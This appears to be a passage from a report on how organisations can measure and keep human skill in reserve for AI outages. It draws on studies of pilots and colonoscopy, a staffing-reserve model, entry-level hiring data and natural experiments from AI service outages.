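Studies of pilots suggest that an audit should test thinking skills separately from hand skills. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* reports on simulator research by Casner and colleagues (2014), in which airline pilots who relied on automation kept their control skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flying requires. Such a pilot may hold the aircraft steady but struggle to work out where it is and what to do next. The paper also cites a 1998 review of research on many kinds of task, which found that unused skills fade faster in tasks that depend on thinking or accuracy than in physical ones.

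Manual skills can fade too. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly chosen airline pilots on a precision approach, in which the pilot follows instrument guidance down to the runway, and linked recent flying to manual performance. The study does not prove that practice made the difference, since pilots who fly by hand more often may differ in other ways, such as the routes they fly.

Audits also need to report results for newcomers and veterans separately. In Norway, AI helped the less experienced doctors but made no clear difference to the experienced ones, and a combined figure would have hidden this.

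Rare cases need their own test because routine work includes too few of them. The Polish doctors found cancer in 6 of 795 unaided colonoscopies before the AI arrived and 8 of 648 afterwards, far too few to show whether they had got worse at finding the most serious growths. The researchers also left out sessile serrated lesions, which can lead to cancer and take more concentration to find. In their reply to the letters, they agreed that any loss of skill might be greater for these lesions.

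The benefits office's audit, with invented results, shows what separate testing can reveal.

| Task | Veterans who passed, of 12 | Newcomers who passed, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a payment by hand | 12 | 8 |
| Sort urgent claims from routine ones | 11 | 7 |
| Work out entitlement on common claims | 8 | 5 |
| Work out entitlement on rare claims | 5 | 0 |

Everyone can issue a payment, which mostly means following steps on a screen, but far fewer can decide how much to pay. The office could handle rare claims today by sending them to the five veterans who passed, but no newcomer is ready to replace them when they retire.

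### Why staff records are weak substitutes

An organisation's headcount can rise while its ability to do an essential task falls, which is a reason to audit staff directly even though existing records of headcount, job titles, certificates and training hours would be much cheaper to use. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* gives the example of ICLR, a machine-learning conference that received 59.8% more papers in 2025 than in 2024. ICLR more than doubled its list of reviewers, so its capacity appeared to have outgrown the workload. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help reach decisions, rose by only 31.9%, so each handled an average of 14.1 papers, up from 11.6.

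Titles and years of service are not much better guides to unaided skill. The Polish doctors were all fully trained and highly experienced, yet detection rates at their four centres ranged from 21.7% to 39.7% before the AI was introduced. Differences between patients probably explain part of that range. In Norway, the less experienced doctors had higher rates than their seniors in every phase, perhaps because they looked more carefully or overestimated the size of polyps.

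A certificate shows that someone met a standard on the day of the examination, using the tools allowed at the time. If a caseworker qualified five years ago and has since only approved drafts, her certificate is evidence of what she could do then. If she used AI in the examination, the certificate may not show that she could do the work unaided even then.

Training hours measure how long a person attended, but the same number of hours can produce very different amounts of learning. In medical education, for instance, simulation with deliberate practice has produced better results than traditional clinical training for specific skills.

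Records are still useful for planning an audit and explaining its results. If records showed that the caseworkers who passed had all decided some claims by hand in the past year, the office would have a reason to give the others the same practice. But it could not find this pattern without testing the caseworkers.

### Skills people lost and skills they never formed

Two caseworkers who fail the same test may need different training. One who used to decide claims by hand but has forgotten some of the rules may need only a short refresher, because people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learn it. One who joined after the language model was introduced and never learned the rules needs the full training, which the office may have stopped offering.

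In the invented audit, 13 of the 20 caseworkers can decide common claims. At 25 claims each, they would complete 325 a day against a minimum of 400, so residual human capacity is about 0.81. Four of the seven who failed are veterans. If a two-week refresher restores their skill, 17 caseworkers can decide 425 claims a day, which is above the minimum. If all seven had been newcomers who needed nine months of training, the office would still have scored 0.81, but its restoration time would have been nine months.

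An auditor can distinguish staff who have lost a skill from those who never had it by asking when each person last did the task without AI and by checking any earlier scores. The answers may be wrong, so it is safer to give everyone who fails a short refresher and then test them on new cases. Those who recover quickly probably had the skill before, and those who barely improve probably never did.

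Oh and colleagues asked heavy users of language models to give them up for four days. One participant, an undergraduate, had never developed the skill of coding unaided. She had always used ChatGPT for coding tasks and doubted that she could do one without it. She also had little wish to learn, and would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had been due that week, so a voluntary audit would miss people like her.

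Shen and Tamkin (2026) directly tested skill formation in an experiment on people learning a programming library, a collection of ready-made code. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* reports that AI help affected how well people learned the library, and the effect depended on how they used the AI. Because the experiment studied people learning something new, it does not show how quickly an experienced programmer forgets.

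AI does not always prevent a skill from forming. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that trainees who had learned with AI scored better on quality measures in later colonoscopies than trainees who had not. They evaluated only six doctors, too few to settle the matter. Such a result is evidence of unaided skill only if trainees perform the later procedures with the AI off.

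### Asking people how dependent they are

A questionnaire costs far less than a test. For example, Oh and colleagues screened their participants with LLM-D12, a questionnaire that measures dependence on language models. They used only its questions about relying on the models to get things done, which together give a score from 6 to 36. The ten people who completed the study scored between 16 and 30.

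The four participants who used language models more than 20 times a day had an average dependence score of 21.5, lower than the 25.5 average of the two who used them 6 to 10 times a day. A sample of ten people, all chosen as frequent users, is not enough to establish how usage and dependence scores are related in general. But it does show that the two measures can rank the same people differently, and neither measures how well people work without the AI.

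People can also misjudge their own unaided ability. During the four days, tasks often took participants longer than they had expected. If a manager had asked them beforehand how they would cope without AI, they would probably have been too optimistic.

Questionnaires are better for deciding what a test should cover than for measuring ability. If half the caseworkers say they dread writing refusal letters without the AI, the audit should include such letters. Repeated surveys can also reveal growing anxiety or a falling willingness to practise, which test scores don't measure. But surveys cannot show whether the office could decide 400 claims a day without the AI.

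Oh and colleagues warn against interpreting their participants' difficulties as lost skill, because the participants had reorganised their work around having an AI. An office that tests its staff directly can make the same mistake. A caseworker may fail on the first morning only because she cannot find the old forms. The office can reduce this problem by holding a practice session before the test, but it should record how long the session takes, since staff would need that time in a real outage too.

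### Cost, fear and coaching

Testing takes staff away from other work. If each payslip takes five minutes, a test of 200 payslips takes one caseworker nearly 17 hours, and testing the whole office takes about 333 hours. The office can cut this total to about 33 hours by giving each person a different set of 20 payslips, half of them forged, and pooling the results. It would then learn how good the team is on average, but very little about any individual.

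Some services can collect much of the evidence during ordinary work. The Polish centres had unaided results because they switched the AI off on certain days, and the Norwegian researchers used a national registry that doctors already filled in. Withholding AI from some patients is easier to defend in colonoscopy, where the evidence of benefit is mixed, than in services where AI clearly prevents serious harm. Randomised trials in colonoscopy have generally shown that AI raises detection, but many observational studies have not.

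Staff may see an audit as a threat to their jobs, and they could be right. A manager who learns that seven caseworkers cannot decide claims unaided might retrain them or conclude that the office no longer needs them. The office can promise in advance to use the results only for training, and can report them by team to avoid naming individuals. The Norwegian registry avoids naming doctors by identifying them with anonymous numbers.

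Another reason not to punish individuals is that their results may rest on too few cases to be reliable. One of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did only 14 colonoscopies in the last phase and found polyps in four of them, a rate of 29%. Finding polyps in one more of the 14 would have raised the rate to 36%. But where a single person's mistake can kill, results can't be fully anonymous, because the service needs to know who failed, as nuclear plants do with their operators.

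Managers may also coach staff for the test. This does little harm if the cases resemble the real work, because preparing for them is useful practice. It becomes a problem when the test is narrower than the job. If every audit plants the same kind of forged payslip, caseworkers will learn to spot that kind and their scores will rise, but they will be no better at catching other forgeries. An outside body could write new cases each time and include at least one unannounced type of error. It could also compare the scores with spot checks of routine unaided work, where a coached team would do noticeably worse than its test results suggest.

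## Calculating how much skilled staff to keep in reserve

A skill audit shows how many people can do a task today. Some of them will leave or get worse at it, and replacements take months to train. An organisation that wants to survive a long AI outage therefore needs more skilled staff than normal AI-assisted operation requires. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, the economist Li Gan and Eric Gan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work out how large this reserve should be for staff who check work for errors. Similar arithmetic applies to staff who do the work themselves.

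### Covering the wait for new staff

The calculation treats skill as a stock that shrinks unless somebody tops it up:

**K′ = qK + u**

K is capacity now and K′ is capacity next period. The survival rate q is the share of today's capacity that lasts until then, and u is the capacity that practice and training add by then.

In Gan and Gan's example, the organisation needs a capacity of 1 and loses 10% each period, so q is 0.9. The automated checker fails today. Training that starts today won't help until four periods from now, so existing staff have to cover today's decisions and those of the next three periods.

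| Starting capacity | Today | After 1 period | After 2 periods | After 3 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 |
| 1.372 | 1.372 | 1.235 | 1.111 | 1.000 |

To have 1 left after three periods, the organisation needs a starting capacity K for which K × 0.9³ = 1. That makes K = 1/0.9³, or about 1.372, which is 37% more than the requirement. If training first counts after L periods, the general rule is:

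**starting capacity = requirement ÷ q^(L − 1)**

The answer is sensitive to both the loss rate and the length of the wait. With a loss of 20% per period instead of 10%, the organisation would need 1.95. With a 10% loss but an eight-period wait, it would need 2.09.

Promising to start retraining the moment the AI fails is no substitute for a reserve. If a manager held exactly 1 and relied on that promise, capacity would drop below the requirement one period after the failure and stay there until the new training took effect.

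Training already under way reduces the reserve needed at the start. If a class due to finish next period will add 0.2, the organisation can start with about 1.15 instead of 1.372. It can also hold less if staff regain skill by working by hand during the outage, if qualified help arrives from elsewhere, or if the outage ends early. A service that can safely postpone its decisions may need no human reserve.

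### Why a better checker can leave people weaker

An organisation with an automated checker has to decide how much practice and training to keep paying for. Gan and Gan's model assumes that the organisation foresees that skills will fade and bears the full loss from every missed error, so the result does not depend on managers being careless.

With the values they chose, the share of errors the organisation detects is:

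**detection = Φ(√(0.25 + K + G) − 1.645)**

K is the staff's trained skill, measured in squared d′ units as in the skill audit. G is the checker's contribution in the same units, and it drops to zero when the checker fails. The 0.25 is what untrained people contribute, and the 1.645 keeps the false alarm rate at 5%. The function Φ is the inverse of z, so it converts a position on the normal curve back into a share.

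According to the formula, a first unit of skill raises detection from 12.6% to 29.9% when there is no checker, a gain of 17 percentage points. With the weakest of the model's three checkers, the gain is about 11 points. With the strongest, detection rises only from 99.1% to 99.4%. Training therefore adds very little to detection while a strong checker is working, even though it would add a great deal during an outage.

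Gan and Gan express this as a condition on m, the probability of missing an error while the checker works:

**∂²m / ∂K∂G > 0**

More skill always lowers m, but the condition means that it lowers m by less when the checker is better. Where the condition holds, a better checker leads the organisation to invest less in skill, unless it was already investing nothing. The condition holds at any false-alarm rate above about 2.3%. It also holds at lower rates if the checker and untrained people together catch at least half of the errors. When the limit on false alarms is very strict and the checker is weak, human and automated evidence can instead make each other more valuable.

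The result also requires that people contribute something while the checker is working. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, skill matters only when the AI fails. A more reliable AI reduces the need for that fallback because it fails less often, but greater capability alone does not.

Gan and Gan simulated three organisations to see how large the effect could be. Each had gone a long time without an outage, and they differed only in their checkers.

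| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection with checker working | Detection when it first fails | Detection 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Replacing the weakest checker with the strongest raises error detection on ordinary days from 86.8% to 99.3%. But in the organisation with the strongest checker, staff do no routine practice and get only a little training. When the checker first fails, they catch 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% in the organisation with the weakest checker. They recover most of the difference within ten periods because retraining starts at once and takes effect from the next period. With the four-period wait in the reserve example, recovery would start later.

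The strongest checker may still be the right choice. Over a long simulated history that included outages, it let through 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the weakest. During the outages alone, however, the strongest let through 41.3% and the weakest 23.0%. An organisation that judged itself by its yearly error rate would see the overall improvement but miss the worse results during outages.

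### The cost of a minimum

A regulator could set a detection floor, the lowest share of errors that staff must always be able to catch without the checker, instead of letting the organisation choose. Gan and Gan calculate how much a 50% floor would add to the combined cost of errors and of maintaining skill. It adds nothing for organisations with the two weaker checkers, which would keep enough skill anyway. With the strongest checker, it raises the combined cost by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807 per period in the model's units. That is still well below the 1.203 for the intermediate checker, so the strongest checker would still be worth choosing over the intermediate one, leaving aside the price of the checkers.

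Catching half of the errors is a modest standard. Catching at least 90% would require a skill of 8.31, more than three times the 2.46 that the organisation with the intermediate checker has.

An organisation can also catch more errors by accepting more false alarms. If staff in the organisation with the strongest checker let the false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20%, they detect 50.6% of errors at the start of an outage instead of 21.5%, which just meets the 50% floor without extra training. In the benefits office, though, caseworkers who were already short of hours would have to question about 80 genuine payslips among 400 urgent claims a day instead of 20. The model leaves out this extra work because it does not include how fast staff work.

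Organisations that don't bear all the harm they cause, which may include hospitals and grid operators, keep even less skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm detects 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%.

A floor is also easier to set than an economically ideal reserve, because it doesn't require an estimate of how often rare outages will happen or how long they will last. Length matters because, in the model, when an AI is down 20% of the time, an organisation has more reason to build skill once an outage has begun if the downtime comes in long stretches than if it occurs at random.

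### What the results depend on

All of these percentages come from a model, and Gan and Gan describe its parameters as illustrative, not estimated. Several assumptions matter a great deal:

- Skill fades by 15% per period without practice or training. The reserve example uses 10%, and neither rate comes from a real workplace. Where skill barely fades, a drop in practice would do less damage.
- The checker is out of action a fifth of the time. If outages were rarer, an organisation that only minimised its expected costs would have less reason to keep a reserve.
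- Staff know when the checker has failed. If it fails silently, they may go on trusting it.
- People and the checker supply independent evidence. If both rely on the same faulty reference list, having two checks is worth less than the formula implies.
- Errors are equally common with and without the checker. A botched system update could both disable the checker and create new errors, and the organisation would then need more skill than the model suggests.

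The studies of colonoscopy and pilots do not test this mechanism, because none of them shows that people invested less in skill as their automation improved. The reserve calculation is more reliable because it works for any cause of skill loss, provided the organisation knows its own survival rate and training time.

### Measuring the inputs

Gan and Gan propose that organisations estimate these quantities from detection tests and training records.

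| Quantity | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|
| Skill required | A chosen detection rate and false-alarm rate |
| Skill held | Tests without the checker, minus the score of untrained people |
| What the checker adds | The difference between scores with and without it |
| What the checker could add | The checker's own score on the same cases |
| Survival rate | Repeated tests, compared with records of practice and training |
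| Wait before training counts | Records of how long earlier trainees took to become competent |
| Training already under way | Training records |

If the checker helps less than it could, staff may be ignoring its evidence or deferring to it when they know better. Retesting the checker on current cases can also reveal a failure that went unnoticed.

In the benefits office's audit, the team had a d′ of 2.0 and untrained recruits had 0.5, which gave a skill of 3.75. Suppose the office wants staff to catch at least half of all forged payslips while flagging 5% of genuine ones. The required d′ is z(0.95) + z(0.50), or 1.645. Squaring that and subtracting 0.25, the square of the recruits' d′, gives a required skill of about 2.46.

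New caseworkers need nine months of training. The team kept about 80% of its skill over a year without practice, so it would keep about 85% over nine months. The office therefore needs a skill level of 2.46 ÷ 0.85, or 2.9, on the day an outage begins. It meets that requirement today. After eighteen more months without practice, its skill would be about 2.7. Staff would still pass a test that covered only the first day of an outage, but they would fall below the standard within five months, well before any recruits were ready.

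As in the skill audit, a single test is too imprecise to show a small decline. Without practice or training, the squared d′ of the organisation with the intermediate checker would fall by only 0.37 in a period, but a test on 200 cases measures it with a standard error of about 0.8.

Gan and Gan propose a long-run study to test whether better checkers weaken human skill, in which many teams receive a checking tool in random order. Researchers would test staff before the tool arrived, track how much they practised and trained, and periodically test them without it. Because teams would start at different times, the researchers could separate the tool's effect from other changes over the same period. They could also give randomly chosen teams extra training to see whether it prevents a decline. If unaided skill held steady while practice fell, the model would be wrong about that task.

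### From skill to a staffing audit

Detection tests cover one part of a job. To keep a whole service running, managers also need to count their skilled staff and find out how soon they could get more.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects nuclear sites to maintain a "nuclear baseline", a record of the posts, skills and staff numbers they need for safety. ONR's guidance for inspectors, *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025), states that a site must show both that every role is covered and that the people in those roles can realistically do the work to the required standard and capacity. Sites also apply a utilisation factor, the share of working time a person is available after leave, training and sickness are deducted. ONR's *Staffing Levels and Task Organisation* calls for enough qualified and experienced people to stay in control under all foreseeable circumstances.

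A similar audit of the benefits office might produce these figures, some of them from the earlier skill audit. All are invented.

| Indicator | Result |
|---|---|
| Qualified people | 13 of 20 can decide common claims unaided |
| Recent practice | 6 of the 13 have decided claims by hand in the past year |
| Age profile | 5 of the 13 expect to retire within five years |
| Trainers available | 5, the veterans who can also decide rare claims |
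| Time to train a replacement | 9 months for a newcomer, 2 weeks for a veteran who needs a refresher |
| Extra hands | 2 people by hand for every 1 with AI, since each checks 50 drafts a day but can decide only 25 claims unaided |

The office can combine several of these figures to work out how many qualified people it needs:

**qualified staff = minimum output ÷ (unaided output per person × availability × share remaining when new staff are ready)**

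The office needs 16 people at their desks to decide 400 urgent claims if each person decides 25. If each is available 80% of the time, it needs 20 on the payroll. If 15% would leave or lose their skill during the nine months it takes to train newcomers, it needs 400 ÷ (25 × 0.80 × 0.85), which rounds up to 24. The office has 13 skilled staff. Refresher courses for the four veterans who failed the audit would bring the total to 17, which is seven fewer than it needs.

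Hiring seven trainees after an outage began would make things worse at first, because the qualified caseworkers keeping the service running would also have to train them. In the hiring model in *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026), each junior worker takes up a fraction of a senior colleague's time. If that fraction were a fifth, seven trainees would take up the time of 1.4 qualified caseworkers, enough to decide 35 claims a day.

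The age profile matters most when the trainers are the people closest to retirement. If all five trainers left together, new staff could no longer be counted on to be ready in nine months, because nobody would remain to run the course. Managers should therefore look at trainers' ages separately from those of the whole staff.

ONR's guidance also uses the baseline to judge reorganisations before they happen. The benefits office could do the same before cutting a post or giving more work to the AI. Removing two veterans might barely affect normal output but leave the office with three trainers instead of five.

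An employer that pays for a reserve of skilled staff may lose it when workers leave. *Managing the Human Fallback* also models workers who can change jobs. Practice at working without AI attracts people to a firm because it builds their skills, but they can take those skills elsewhere. If former caseworkers stay in the profession, society may still have the capacity that the office paid for, but the office cannot count on it in its plan.

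### Entry-level hiring as an early signal

An organisation's future experienced workers will come from today's junior staff, so a fall in entry-level hiring could signal a smaller reserve years before any shortage appears. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) likewise argues that if fewer juniors gain deep experience, fewer people will later be able to judge AI output, and each check will cost more.

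*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81), compared with a gap of 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, so fewer are starting these careers.

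Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused this. Lambert and Schindler argue that remote work is a better explanation, because it makes juniors harder to supervise and slows their learning. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, UK, Canada and Australia. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely those best suited to remote work. Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predict a similar fall in the junior share of new hires when analysed separately. When Lambert and Schindler include both, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero. They do not rule out an effect of AI. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers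 in jobs exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

The payroll data do not support the remote-work explanation as clearly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the most and least exposed fifths of occupations and find a gap of about 18 percentage points among young workers. Controlling for Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work reduces the gap only to 15 points, while controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces it to 9. With controls for remote work, education and interest rates together, the gap is 8 points and no longer statistically significant. Education may be a rival explanation, or it may indicate which occupations rely on the kind of knowledge that AI reproduces best.

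The gap was also much smaller in a national survey from 2022 to 2024, at about 2 points (with a margin of error that includes zero) compared with 13 in the payroll sample. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration. These fields include many of the services a society would most need to keep running without AI, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to their future staffing.

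An occupation that trains too few juniors will eventually run short of experienced people, whether the cause is AI, remote work or something else. The cause therefore matters less for a staffing reserve than it does in the debate about AI and jobs, but it matters more for choosing a remedy. More time alongside senior colleagues might help if remote work is to blame. If AI has taken over the tasks juniors used to learn from, they need work set aside for them to do without AI, even when they sit in the same room as their seniors.

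A recovery in hiring would not prove that the reserve was safe, because a firm could hire plenty of juniors and still produce too few experts. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) models a firm in which people become senior only by practising tasks the AI does not cover. In its main scenario, the junior share of staff rises from 58% to 66% by 2035, yet from 2032 the firm has too few seniors for the work that needs them. The dates depend on assumptions that nobody has verified, including how quickly AI absorbs expert knowledge.

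The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks US employment trends, but a hospital or benefits office needs figures for its own functions. It could record how many trainees it hires, how many later pass an unaided test, and how many hours they spend working without AI.

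## What outages and forced withdrawals have shown

A staffing reserve is based on guesses about how people would cope if their AI disappeared. Outages can test some of those guesses because they happen fairly often and remove AI from real work without warning. Researchers have compared people's output during outages with their normal output and found that some kept up their usual pace while others put work off until the AI returned. Most of the evidence comes from interruptions of a few hours, when waiting is often sensible.

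### Reading an outage as an experiment

A natural experiment is an event that changes people's circumstances for reasons unrelated to what a researcher wants to study. An AI outage can serve as one because its timing usually depends on a fault at the supplier, not on the user's skill or workload. Researchers compare output during the outage with output at similar times without an outage, and ideally also with the output of a group that kept its AI.

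Suppose the benefits office's language model is down from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. on a Tuesday. In those four hours the caseworkers decide 150 claims, compared with about 500 on other recent Tuesday mornings, so output falls to 0.30 of normal. But a neighbouring office with a different AI supplier decides 450 claims instead of its usual 500, or 0.90 of normal, because a government database that both offices use is slow. Dividing 0.30 by 0.90 gives 0.33, which is a better estimate of the effect of losing the AI.

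Some of the missing work was only delayed. In the afternoon the caseworkers decided 550 claims instead of the usual 500, which cleared 50 of the 350 they had put aside that morning. Over the whole day they decided 700 claims, or 0.70 of normal. The outage therefore looks severe if the researcher counts only the morning, but moderate if the count covers the whole day.

Some of the 150 claims may also have been decided with AI. If four caseworkers pasted claims into another company's chatbot on their phones and decided 60 that way, the office decided only 90 by hand. Output during an outage can also understate what people can do without AI, because they may choose to wait. Each of the 20 caseworkers can decide 25 claims a day by hand, so together they could have decided 250 in half a day. They decided fewer because they expected the model back by lunchtime and saw little point in starting the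 slow way.

A comparison of output during an outage with normal output has to use the same hours and weekdays, because outages do not happen at random times. Some happen because too many people are using the service at once. Output would normally be high at such times, so a comparison with an average hour would understate the fall.

### Wu's registry of outages

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, built a registry of AI outages and used it to study people who write automated trading software. The registry covers 30 providers from January 2025 to October 2026. Wu gathered 8,189 reports from companies' status pages, their own accounts of failures, archived pages and news stories, then merged duplicates, which left 5,868 incidents. The Chinese supplier Moonshot, for example, had opened 35 separate hourly reports during a single outage in July 2026.

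That total is larger than the number of AI outages in the ordinary sense. Companies that develop AI models account for 3,085 of the incidents. Most of the others happened at cloud, coding and blockchain services that Wu included for comparison. The AI companies had 709 incidents that disrupted tools developers use and lasted between one hour and 24 hours. Anthropic and OpenAI together had 478 of these, about five a week, and they lasted 3.6 hours on average.

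The people in the study run trading bots on Ethereum, a public blockchain. A bot might buy a token on one exchange and sell it for slightly more on another. Operators release a new bot by publishing its code on the blockchain, which also records the bot's trades. The blockchain therefore shows when operators release new software and when their existing software runs.

Wu counted how many of 8,997 operators released new trading software each day and related the count to the hours of disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI. Leaving out adjustments for the weekday and month, the model is:

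**expected releases = exp(a + b₀H₀ + b₁H₁ + b₂H₂ + b₃H₃)**

H₀ is the number of hours of disruption that day, H₁ the number the day before, and so on. An eight-hour disruption multiplies releases by exp(8b₀) on the same day, by exp(8b₁) on the next, and by exp(8b₂) and exp(8b₃) on the two days after that.

| Day | Operators releasing new software, relative to normal | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
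| Day of the disruption | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| 1 day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| 2 days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| 3 days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

Wu explains the two low points by the stages of software development. An outage delays programs that are nearly ready, which lowers releases the same day. It also interrupts programs that are still being written, which lowers releases two days later, when those programs would have come out. The delayed programs then appear on the third day.

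The rebound is the least certain part of this account, because its interval includes 1 and operators may not have caught up on any releases. If the estimates are right, operators lost the equivalent of 0.85 of a normal day's releases over the first three days and made up 0.23, about a quarter of that loss, on the fourth. Over all four days, releases were 15% below normal, with an interval from almost no loss to 31%. The model covers only those four days, so it would miss programs released later.

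Eight hours is also more than twice the average length of a disruption. In Wu's model, each extra hour lowers same-day releases by a constant proportion, about 5%, so a four-hour disruption would lower them to about 82% of normal.

Several checks support the link with AI. The operators also publish much code unrelated to trading, and the number publishing any code hardly changed on disruption days. A general slump in Ethereum activity would have reduced that number too. Allowing for cloud outages on the same day made almost no difference, and releases did not consistently rise or fall in the hours before a disruption began. Four other ways of identifying the operators gave same-day figures between 0.62 and 0.73.

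The hour-by-hour results are less clear. In hours when any of the AI companies had a disruption, the number of new trading programs was 0.96 of normal, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.38. The number fell clearly, to 0.68 of normal, only in hours when OpenAI had a disruption. Perhaps most of these developers used OpenAI's tools, but Wu cannot confirm this because the blockchain does not record which AI anyone uses.

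### Building and running

Bots that were already running kept trading. Trades that exploit price differences ran at 0.99 of their normal rate across all disrupted hours, with an interval from 0.96 to 1.02. Wu found similar results on Base, a second, cheaper blockchain, although trades there fell by about 5% during OpenAI's disruptions.

One kind of trade, liquidation, did fall sharply. In a liquidation, a bot repays part of someone's loan and takes their collateral at a discount, which it can do only after the collateral has lost value. In Wu's comparisons with nearby days, liquidations during outages ran at between a quarter and a half of their normal rate. Wu does not settle whether the outages caused the drop. They may have coincided with quiet periods when few loans were in trouble, and in some comparisons liquidations were already low before the outage began.

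The difference between the two results matters well beyond trading. AI can help people build a tool that then works without it, or it can be used every time the service runs. The benefits office uses a language model to read each claim, so losing the model disrupts its work within minutes. If a hospital's engineers used AI to write an operating-theatre scheduling program that contains no AI, the hospital could lose every language model and notice nothing for months, until a new ward opened and somebody had to change the code.

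A dependence on AI for building software is therefore easy to miss in a short outage or exercise. Managers would need to ask how long their existing software would stay useful without changes, and whether anyone could change it without AI. Wu notes that trading bots need constant engineering because exchanges change their systems, so a long enough outage would probably reduce trading as well.

The fact that trading continued is weak evidence of human resilience, because a bot that waited for a language model would lose to faster bots. Ethereum adds a new block of transactions every 12 seconds, and a successful bot decides within milliseconds, whereas a request to a language model takes seconds. An outage would have a much more direct effect on services where AI can take part in the live work, such as processing claims or reading medical scans.

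The 0.67 figure also doesn't measure how much people can still do without AI. It counts all releases regardless of quality, including programs that developers had finished before the AI failed. It also averages over people who never used the disrupted service and people who switched to another. If only half of the operators relied on the service, an overall fall to 0.67 would mean a fall to 0.34 among those who did. But some of them could probably have written the program by hand and preferred to wait a day.

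### Support agents and Italian programmers

Results for customer-support agents were more encouraging. Wu reports that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found that agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when the assistant went down. They seem to have learned something lasting from it, the opposite of the loss of skill that some researchers suspect in colonoscopy.

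The kind of task may explain part of the difference between the agents and the trading programmers. Customers tend to ask the same questions, so an agent who has seen a hundred good suggested answers can reuse them. A programmer with a new trading strategy has to solve a problem that the AI has not already solved. The agents also kept dealing with customers while the assistant helped, and they would have had much less chance to learn from it if it had answered customers by itself.

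Italy provided a longer test in 2023, when a temporary ban made ChatGPT unavailable there for four weeks. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared programmers in Italy with those in France and Portugal. It covered 88,022 programmers who shared their work on the code-hosting site GitHub, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. It used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in France and Portugal from the change in Italy over the same period.

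Losing ChatGPT reduced the programmers' code output (new projects, changes to code and proposals to merge those changes) by 6.4% and their use of programming languages that were new to them by 8.4%. When ChatGPT came back, knowledge sharing, such as reviewing a colleague's code, rose by 9.6%. The effect on output was largest for less experienced programmers, while the main effects for experienced ones were on learning and sharing knowledge.

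Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied the same ban and reached a different conclusion. According to Bonabi and colleagues, they compared the four days before the ban with its first four days and found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of code people produced. Less experienced programmers even improved, but the number of reported problems that programmers closed fell.

Both findings may be right. Bonabi and colleagues argue that software development goes through cycles of design, writing and testing, so four days is too short to see the full effect. A programmer can spend the first week finishing work that ChatGPT had already helped plan. But other differences between the three countries, such as public holidays, have more time to affect the result over four months.

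People could also have got round the ban by using another AI or a VPN, which hides the user's location. Bonabi and colleagues tested for this and concluded that it was unlikely to have changed their results much. The ban's great advantage as an experiment was that it removed ChatGPT from everyone in the country at once, whereas the developers in METR's study could decline to take part or hold back the tasks they least wanted to do without AI.

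Most services could easily tolerate a fall of 6.4%, but the figure is out of date as a guide to dependence. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only four months before the ban, and many of the programmers in the sample probably never used it. Those who did had learned to program without it. Someone who has delegated most of their coding for three years, or who learned to code with AI from the start, could lose far more.

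Wu also cites five studies that use AI outages to examine financial markets. For instance, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) looked at investors' trading during ChatGPT outages, and Cao, Wang and Yang (2026) looked at how easily people can trade cryptocurrency. Wu objects that these studies rely on one or two AI providers and do not separate outages by cause. They are also less useful for measuring human capacity, because a market's total volume or price combines people who lost their AI with people who never had it, and does not show whether any trader knew how to manage without it.

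### When the second supplier fails too

On the morning of 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages. Ticong (2026) compared the companies' records in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, began reporting problems within minutes of each other shortly after 9:25 a.m. Eastern Time. OpenAI followed at 10:43, and all three had recovered by 1:07 p.m.

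Ticong calculated that the three services were affected simultaneously for 93 minutes, measured from the start of OpenAI's problems to the end of Anthropic's. That period may include time when ChatGPT was working, because Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed its first fault after about half an hour and later recorded a second period of errors. Some users kept their access throughout.

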